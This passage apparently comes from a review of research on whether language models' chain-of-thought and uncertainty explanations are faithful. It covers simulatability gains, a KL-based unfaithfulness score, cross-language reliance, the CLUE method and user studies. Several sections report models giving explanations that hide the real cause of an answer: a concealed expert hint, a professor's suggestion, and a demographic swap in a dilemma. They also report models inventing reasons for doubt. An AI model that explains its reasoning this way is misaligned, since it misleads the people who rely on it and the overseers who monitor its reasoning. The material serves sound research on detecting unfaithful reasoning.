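Pooling also mixes very different models. The next table separates them. A dash means that there were fewer than ten predictions.

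| Model | Gain, high | Gain, medium | Gain, low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.8 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.2 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.3 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 13.5 | 9.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.8 | 8.6 | — |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5 | 9.1 | — |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.4 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.5 | 11.6 | 33.1 |
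| Gemma 3 12B | 14.7 | 12.1 | −4.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 12.8 | — |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6.8 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 7.7 | 5.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.2 | 10.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.2 | 11.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.4 | 12.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.5 | 13.8 | — |

In all eight proprietary models, the gain was larger with high confidence than with medium. Among the ten open models, it was larger in five and smaller in five. The gain with low confidence wasn't always the smallest, and for GPT-5 nano it was the largest, but most of the low-confidence figures are based on few cases. The 95% interval for GPT-5 nano's figure runs from 5 to 40 points.

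The gains in this appendix are higher than in the main results, where no model gained more than 10.8 points, so the appendix apparently uses a different selection of explanations or observers. But the difference between high and medium confidence in the proprietary models is too consistent to be due to chance.

It may not reflect faithfulness, because a model that is unsure of its answer may also answer related questions differently from run to run, which makes those answers hard to predict whatever its explanation contains. Suppose a model is unsure about a patient and says "heart disease" for a similar patient in 60% of runs. Nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. If observers are already right 55% of the time without the explanation, even a perfectly faithful one can add only 5 points. The first table fits this account, because observers were also worse at predicting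 low-confidence cases before they read anything. Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two of their models overall. Estimating it separately for each confidence level would show whether the explanations themselves differ.

### Uncertain answers and unneeded steps

The tests so far measure whether a chain of thought affects the answer, or whether an explanation helps predict it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, test whether the model uses its steps the way the chain's logic suggests. If a conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 but the model also relies on step 1, the chain's logic is a misleading account of how the model reached that conclusion.

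To measure this, a separate language model reads the chain and picks out, for each step and for the final answer, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. The researchers then calculate the tested model's token probabilities in three situations: with the question and all the earlier steps, with the question and only the supporting steps, and with the question alone. They compare the results with a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities P departs from another set Q:

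KL(P, Q) = Σ P(token) · log₂ [P(token) / Q(token)]

This is zero when the two sets are identical. For each step they add up two such quantities over its tokens:

D₁ = KL(with all earlier steps, with supporting steps only)

D₂ = KL(with supporting steps only, with the question alone)

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ measures how much the model uses steps that it doesn't logically need, and D₂ measures how much it uses the steps it does need. The score for the whole chain is calculated by adding D₁ and D₂ over all the steps and the answer before dividing.

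Suppose a chain for the peaches problem contains "Jake has 17" and "Steven has 11 more than Jake", which together support the answer 28, plus one extra sentence. The probabilities below are invented and assume that the only other possible answer is 6.

| Extra sentence | P(28), all steps | P(28), supporting steps | P(28), question alone | D₁ | D₂ | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me set this out clearly." | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.132 | 1% |
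| "I remember this one, and it comes to 28." | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.261 | 0.132 | 66% |

With the second sentence, the model gets more of its certainty from the remembered answer than from the argument, and the score shows it.

Liu, Zhang and Lei tested the measure by giving a Qwen3 model its own earlier answer, adding that an expert considered it correct, and telling the model not to mention this. The answer's unfaithfulness score rose on all three datasets, for example from 2.9% to 6.2% on a set of competition maths problems. The score should rise in this test, but 6.2% is still low for a model that was given the answer, probably because the measure only compares how the model uses different parts of its chain. It doesn't cover a hint in the question or a memorised answer, because neither is a step in the chain.

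Using a different model to pick out the supporting steps made little difference to the scores. The links that three models found overlapped by 92% to 95% on average.

The researchers then correlated unfaithfulness with the entropy of the answer's tokens. The table shows rank correlations for the larger of two Qwen3 models.

| Dataset | Unfaithfulness of the answer | D₁ of the answer | D₂ of the answer | Unfaithfulness of the whole chain |
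|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (facts from several documents) | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Across all the models and datasets, the correlation between the answer's entropy and its unfaithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. These correlations are strong for this field, and they suggest that answers are more faithful when the model is more certain of them. But the unfaithfulness of the whole chain had no clear link with the answer's uncertainty. The strong correlations are therefore for the less useful quantity, because a reader wants to know whether the whole explanation is faithful. Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right.

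Much of the strong correlation may come from the formula itself. When a model gives an answer a probability close to 1, a moderate change in the odds barely changes that probability. Suppose that leaving out the unneeded steps always divides the odds of the answer 28 by three. If the probability of 28 starts at 0.999, it drops to 0.997, and D₁ is 0.0013 bits. If it starts at 0.70, it drops to 0.44, and D₁ is 0.20 bits. D₁ is more than 150 times larger for the uncertain answer, even though the odds changed by the same factor.

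Dividing by D₁ + D₂ would correct for this if D₂ shrank in the same way, but it usually doesn't. D₂ compares the supporting steps with no steps, and a model that is certain given its chain can still be quite uncertain given only the question. In the table, D₂ is only weakly related to entropy on the two maths datasets. So a nearly certain answer tends to get a small D₁ and an ordinary D₂, and therefore a low unfaithfulness score.

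Low entropy doesn't mathematically guarantee a small D₁. A model could be certain when given all its steps and very unsure when given only the supporting ones, as in the example with the remembered answer, and D₁ would then be large. There is also some evidence that the formula doesn't fully explain the link between entropy and unfaithfulness. The same formula applies to every step, yet the correlation between a step's entropy and its unfaithfulness weakened with distance from the answer and sometimes reversed. But the effect of near-certainty should be weaker in the middle of a chain anyway, because the entropy of a sentence there mostly reflects choices of wording, and few whole sentences are as predictable as a final answer.

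A simple check would be to recalculate D₁ with randomly chosen steps in place of the supporting ones. If this version correlated with entropy just as strongly, the original correlation would not be evidence about faithfulness.

### More reliance on reasoning where models know less

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a case where lower confidence went with more faithful explanations. They gave four open models the same 1,347 exam questions in eight languages, ranging from English, which has an enormous amount of text to learn from, to Yoruba, which has very little. Half the subjects, such as clinical knowledge and world religions, depend mainly on knowing facts, and the other half, such as algebra and formal logic, depend mainly on reasoning.

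Resck and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering the chain of thought and measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. In one version, replacing a single word of the chain with its opposite noticeably changed the probability for 4% of answers to the knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. They explain this with what they call the reliance hypothesis, which says that a model follows its written reasoning, mistakes included, only when it can't recall the fact.

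The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from comparing the same question in two languages. On knowledge questions that a model answered properly in both English and Yoruba, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba in 80 cases and only in English in 9. On reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40. This much smaller imbalance fits the hypothesis because a model has to work through an algebra problem in any language.

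The evidence has weaknesses. Models produced a usable chain and answer for 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, and the questions that remained may be unusual. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The trend for knowledge questions was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only correct answers.

Models were also less confident in the languages where they relied more on their reasoning. For knowledge questions with an altered word, the correlation between average confidence in the answer and average reliance on the reasoning was −0.97 across the eight languages. But among the answers within one language, the average correlation was −0.01, so an unsure answer was not a sign that the model had used its reasoning.

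An invented example shows how both can be true. The table counts how many of 1,000 answers in each language depended on the chain of thought.

| | Confident answers | Unsure answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 36 of 900 (4%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Yoruba | 105 of 300 (35%) | 245 of 700 (35%) |
| Both languages | 141 of 1,200 (12%) | 249 of 800 (31%) |

With all languages combined, unsure answers depended on the chain of thought more than twice as often as confident ones. Within each language, confidence made no difference. The combined gap appears only because most of the unsure answers are in Yoruba, where the model relies on its chain of thought more often for a reason other than uncertainty. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses within them.

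The pattern also appeared in other tests. Resck and colleagues calculated the correlation for 216 combinations of faithfulness score, alteration, confidence measure and type of question. Its absolute value averaged 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

The same could have happened with the five datasets of Tanneru and colleagues. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two datasets, one of yes-or-no questions and one of maths problems.

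| | Agreement between explanations | Faithfulness by early answering |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, easy | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Yes-or-no, hard | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| **Yes-or-no, average** | **0.45** | **0.10** |
| Maths, easy | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Maths, hard | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| **Maths, average** | **0.75** | **0.40** |

Within each dataset, more agreement goes with less faithfulness, even though the two averages alone suggest the opposite. A teacher who had two explanations of maths problems and trusted the one with higher agreement would pick the less faithful one. We can't tell from Tanneru and colleagues' averages whether their data follow this pattern, but the positive correlations that Da and colleagues found within datasets for the embedding method suggest that this is a real possibility.

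### Why the results conflict

The table sets out what each group of researchers compared.

| Study | Measure of uncertainty | Test of faithfulness | Compared across | Were more certain cases more faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanneru and colleagues | Agreement between chains of thought | Early answering | Datasets | Yes, for four of five |
| Da and colleagues | Variation between graphs | Early answering | Questions in one dataset | Weakly, in eight of ten cases |
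| Mayne and colleagues | Stated confidence | Simulatability gain | Confidence levels in one model | Yes for proprietary models, mixed for open ones |
| Liu, Zhang and Lei | Entropy of the answer | Use of unneeded steps | Responses to different questions | Yes for the answer, no clear link for the chain |
| Resck and colleagues | Probability of the answer | Altering the chain | Languages, and answers in one language | The reverse across languages, no link within them |

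Some of the disagreement is about what counts as faithful. If a model can already answer that Steven has 28 peaches before it writes out the sum, early answering and the tests of Resck and colleagues rate its chain as unfaithful. But if the model also adds correctly in every similar problem, the explanation helps an observer predict its answers and gets a high simulatability gain. Higher confidence can therefore accompany lower faithfulness on one kind of test and higher faithfulness on the other, and both results can be correct.

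In the studies by Resck and colleagues and by Liu, Zhang and Lei, a model that is unsure of its answer may rely more heavily on the text it has already written. Resck and colleagues count this as faithful because the text affected the answer, but Liu, Zhang and Lei count it as unfaithful if the model relied on steps that the answer doesn't logically need.

Even within one study, the choice of test can change the result. Resck and colleagues also tried early answering, keeping only the first third of each chain. Of their four alterations, only this one showed no significant trend on knowledge questions. On reasoning questions the trend reversed, and models depended less on the rest of the chain in languages with little text. Tanneru and colleagues and Da and colleagues both relied on early answering, so their results might have been quite different with another test.

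The level of comparison matters at least as much. Differences between datasets or languages might help a developer decide where to check a model's reasoning most carefully. For example, Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring chains of thought may be most informative in languages with little text, where researchers rarely test it. But the user who asks about Jake's peaches has one explanation in one language, and a correlation of −0.97 across languages doesn't help them judge whether that explanation is faithful.

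Harder questions tend to make models less certain, and they also make models depend more on their written steps. In any study that mixes easy and hard questions, this effect of difficulty can hide a real link between certainty and faithfulness or create a false one. Bentham and colleagues made a similar objection about accuracy.

A better study would compare faithful and unfaithful explanations of the *same* answer. Zaman and Srivastava's edited models provide such pairs, since one has Berlin as the capital of France and the other has London. Researchers could ask each model how confident it is in the explanation that Paris is not the capital because Berlin is, and measure how often that reason recurs when the model explains its answer again. If the scores were no higher for the model edited to have Berlin as the capital, they would be measuring something other than faithfulness. None of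 the five studies includes a comparison like this.

### Confident, consistent and unfaithful

These measures are also likely to miss some of the worst cases, because the model will be both certain and consistent when a factor that the explanation leaves out is always present and determines the answer.

A model might memorise the peaches problem along with a standard solution. It then writes 100% when asked for its confidence. If it is given the problem ten times, it writes the same three steps each time, so the agreement score is 1. The token probabilities are all high because the model is reciting. The steps are true, so a filter for false claims removes none of them. The explanation does well on all four measures, although the model never added 17 and 11. A tester could detect this by changing Jake's 17 peaches to 19. If the model writes "19 + 11" and still answers 28, its explanation doesn't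 describe how it got the answer.

A hint has the same effect. If the prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is 6, and the model goes along with it, resampling the explanation or paraphrasing only the question leaves that remark in place. Each run then produces the answer 6 and a tidy subtraction, and none mentions the professor. Because the remark is in every prompt, more repeats make the agreement score more precise but don't help the tester find the cause.

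GPT-5.2's explanation of the self-driving car dilemma in Mayne and colleagues' study may be a real example. It failed when the researchers swapped the men and the women, a change that should not have mattered according to the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, a competing company's model, gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma, so checking whether different models agree would not have exposed the mistake either.

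Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were hiding social bias in general. When models predicted people's income, changing a person's sex, race or age did not affect the risk of a highly misleading explanation, but changing their education made one about 1.6 times as likely. The models seem to have had trouble explaining how they used the details most relevant to the task. A model could have that trouble in every run and still show no uncertainty.

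Faithful explanations can also have high uncertainty. If a model uses a different method in each run and describes each one accurately, its agreement score will be low, and a reader who takes that as a warning will reject faithful explanations.

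## Telling readers where the uncertainty comes from

Readers can tell from a low confidence score that a model is unsure, but not what to do about it. Suppose a model checks a claim against two news reports and gives its verdict with 45% confidence. Its confidence could be low because the reports contradict each other, in which case the reader should find out which is more reliable, or because neither report addresses the claim, in which case the reader needs reports that do.

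*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) proposes CLUE, a method in which a model writes an explanation of its own uncertainty. The paper cites earlier research in which professional fact-checkers wanted to see the work behind a verdict so that they could decide what to check next.

### How CLUE builds an explanation

CLUE starts with a claim and two or more pieces of evidence. Here is an invented case in which the evidence conflicts:

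- **Claim:** Vitamin D prevents colds.
- **Evidence 1:** Volunteers who took vitamin D had fewer colds than those who took a placebo.
- **Evidence 2:** A larger trial found no difference in colds between the two groups.

The method first measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. The model gives a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Suppose these are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Their entropy is 1.51 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. With only the first piece of evidence, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07, with an entropy of 0.56 bits. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from adding the second piece of evidence.

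CLUE then looks for pairs of phrases linked inside the model. Language models compute attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. CLUE takes these weights from the part of the model's last layer that matters most for the verdict. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a group form a phrase. Another model, GPT-4o, labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

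| Compared texts | Phrases | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence 1 | "prevents colds", "fewer colds" | Agree |
| Claim and evidence 2 | "prevents colds", "no difference" | Disagree |
| Evidence 1 and evidence 2 | "fewer colds", "no difference" | Disagree |

Finally, the three pairs with the strongest links go into a prompt, and the model uses them to write its verdict and an explanation. It might write that the first study supports the claim, but that its own confidence is low because a larger trial found no difference. A reader would then know to compare the two studies.

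A variant called steering also changes the model's attention while it writes. Steering cuts the relative weight of everything outside the selected phrases to a hundredth in 100 places inside the model, chosen for their effect on entropy. Both versions need access to the model's internals, so they don't work with closed models. They add about two seconds to the 15 the model otherwise takes to explain a verdict.

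CLUE selects phrases for their influence on the verdict, not on the uncertainty, so its explanation may leave out the source of the doubt. For example, if one study strongly supports a claim and a vague remark elsewhere casts some doubt on it, the phrases that most influence the verdict may all come from the study.

### Testing whether the text matches the uncertainty

Sun and colleagues adapted the faithfulness test that inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question. They measured how much each inserted word changed the entropy of the verdict and checked whether the explanation mentioned the word. If inserting "allegedly" before "found" changes the entropy a lot, a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the correlation between the size of the entropy change and whether the explanation mentions the word, so 0 means no relationship.

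They used 600 health claims (HealthVer) and 600 claims from fact-checking websites (DRUID), with 12 altered versions of each. For comparison, they used an ordinary prompt with three worked examples to ask the same models to find the influential pairs themselves and explain their uncertainty.

| Claims and model | Ordinary prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
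| HealthVer, OLMo 2 13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma 2 9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo 2 13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma 2 9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the ordinary prompt, the explanations were less likely to mention a word if it had a large effect. CLUE corrected this in every row, but the resulting correlations are tiny, and the highest, 0.102, accounts for about 1% of the variation. Four of the six steering results are statistically significant at the 1% level, but that calculation wrongly treats the 12 versions of each claim as independent.

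The model seems to matter at least as much as the method. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.12 on HealthVer with the ordinary prompt, better than any result in the table. CLUE raised the score to 0.16, and steering raised it to 0.18.

The test also doesn't measure the direction of the change. If "allegedly" makes the model less certain, an explanation with the opposite claim still gets full credit for mentioning the word. Such an explanation would badly mislead readers, because CLUE's text consists mostly of statements that one phrase raised the model's certainty and another lowered it.

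The models also don't keep closely to the pairs they receive. In the main tests, the explanations mentioned 8% to 44% of the supplied pairs, and 20% to 83% of the pairs they mentioned had not been supplied. Steering improved coverage in every case.

Some of the supplied pairs are also faulty. Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand and found that GPT-4o had labelled 86% of them correctly. In 35 pairs, at least one phrase was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". Thirteen of the 21 mislabelled pairs appeared in the explanations.

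### What the raters preferred

Twelve people recruited online each ranked three explanations for each of ten claims: one from the ordinary prompt, one from CLUE and one from CLUE with steering. Sun and colleagues report that raters found one of the two CLUE explanations the most helpful in 73% of cases and the ordinary one in 28%.

Two of the three options were CLUE explanations, so random choices would favour CLUE 67% of the time, and with 120 rankings, chance could easily produce 73%. For overall quality, raters favoured CLUE 68% of the time, and the average ranks were 1.91 for CLUE, 1.93 for CLUE with steering and 1.97 for the ordinary prompt, where 1 is best. CLUE did best on avoiding irrelevant or repetitive content, where raters chose it 76% of the time.

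The raters also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), their agreement was below 0.16 in 18 of 20 comparisons. This study is weak evidence that raters prefer CLUE, though a larger one might find a real preference.

### An explanation of uncertainty can be wrong too

CLUE measures how unsure the model is of its verdict and then explains that uncertainty, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the explanation itself. The model could be unsure about vitamin D because its training data contained contradictory claims, and still attribute its uncertainty to the two trials it was given. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CLUE covers only conflict and agreement in the evidence, not gaps in the model's knowledge, missing evidence or conflict between the evidence and what the model has learned.

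Models readily make up reasons for doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered a physics question about a moving cart that hits another cart and sticks to it. The model correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was *not* sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When told to explain why it was sure, it confidently defended the same answer. The instruction determined which explanation the model wrote, regardless of how uncertain it actually was.

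Comparing repeated CLUE explanations might not expose an invented reason, because every prompt would contain the same three pairs of phrases.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Whether any of this helps depends on how people respond to it. In experiments, Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, along with the model's explanations. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. The questions were hard enough that most participants had to rely on the explanations.

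In one part of the study, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. The shortest responses had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses.

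Longer explanations therefore raised readers' trust without making that trust more accurate. The experiment didn't vary fluency separately, so it can't show whether polished wording has the same effect.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found a similar problem in a preregistered experiment with 308 people (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

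People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The evidence for this is weaker, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiment did not show people any measure of uncertainty, but the result suggests that highlighting a contradiction within an explanation could help readers more than adding more text supporting the answer.

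### Whether hedges improve judgement

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. People were least confident in answers with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure" and most confident with "I am sure". Such phrases can help readers only if they match the model's real uncertainty, and earlier sections showed that they often don't.

To estimate the benefit of well-matched hedges, the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to fit the model's token probabilities. For example, they kept "I am not sure" only when the answer had a low probability. The table shows how well, measured by AUROC, different judgements separated right answers from wrong ones.

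| Model | Model's own probabilities | People who saw ordinary explanations | People who saw matched hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched hedges closed roughly a third to two-thirds of the gap between people and the model. People's confidence also became better calibrated. For GPT-3.5, the average difference between their confidence and the model's accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.15.

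These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence to get the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the boundaries they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, which is still above 0.59.

Hedges that matched the model's confidence improved people's judgements about the model, but not the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. People chose these answers after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the right one and can't look it up.

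Hedges may help more when people have other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. Most groups saw responses from a fictional search engine, with links they could follow. When the responses contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with the system less often and gave more right answers than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

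The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they gave no information about which answers to doubt. They probably helped by making people more cautious in general. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. General caution is useful when a system is often wrong, but with a more accurate system, random hedges could discourage people from accepting correct answers.

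Both experiments with hedges concerned answer uncertainty.

### Explaining the doubt or just giving a number

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of uncertainty with a plain number. The 208 participants were recruited online and were not professional fact-checkers. Each person saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which the researchers had produced with CLUE and lightly edited. Another group saw an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

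Everyone could open the two pieces of evidence behind each verdict. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

| | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of verdict | Verdict and number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
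| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People rated explanations of uncertainty half a standard deviation more helpful than the number alone, a medium-sized effect. But they rated ordinary explanations of the verdict just as highly, so the benefit may come from having any explanation. Neither kind significantly affected how often people used right or wrong verdicts, or how much they trusted the system. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones.

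Easy access to the evidence may have hidden a difference between the groups. Sun, the lead author of the CLUE paper, suggests that it made up for weaknesses in the explanations. People who saw only the number were much more likely to open all the evidence. Explanations might matter more where checking the evidence takes time, but they could also do more harm there, because readers would be less likely to notice when an explanation misrepresents its sources.

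For example, one explanation dealt with the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. One piece of evidence had a headline *denying* that a professor had said this, but CLUE picked out the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" and treated them as agreeing with the claim. Mistakes like this may be why one participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

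The number was also easy to misread as a probability. The system judged the windmill claim false with 31% certainty, which the researchers calculated from entropy. If they subtracted the entropy in bits from 1, for example, 31% would correspond to a probability of about 0.8 that the claim was false. A reader who took 31% as that probability would expect the system to have judged the claim true.

People paid attention to the certainty number, using 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had chosen claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally common at both levels. Following the number therefore couldn't help people choose better, and the experiment can't show whether an accurate number would help.

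This study also showed people how uncertain the answer was. None of these experiments showed readers how uncertain the explanation was, for example with an agreement score or a warning that one step might be wrong. A researcher could test whether such information helps by giving pupils worked solutions to problems like the one about peaches, some with a faulty step, and showing half of the pupils a score for each step. If the scores helped, those pupils would find more of the faulty steps than the other pupils, without rejecting more of the sound ones.

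Sun also recommends testing the same explanations for both faithfulness and usefulness to readers.
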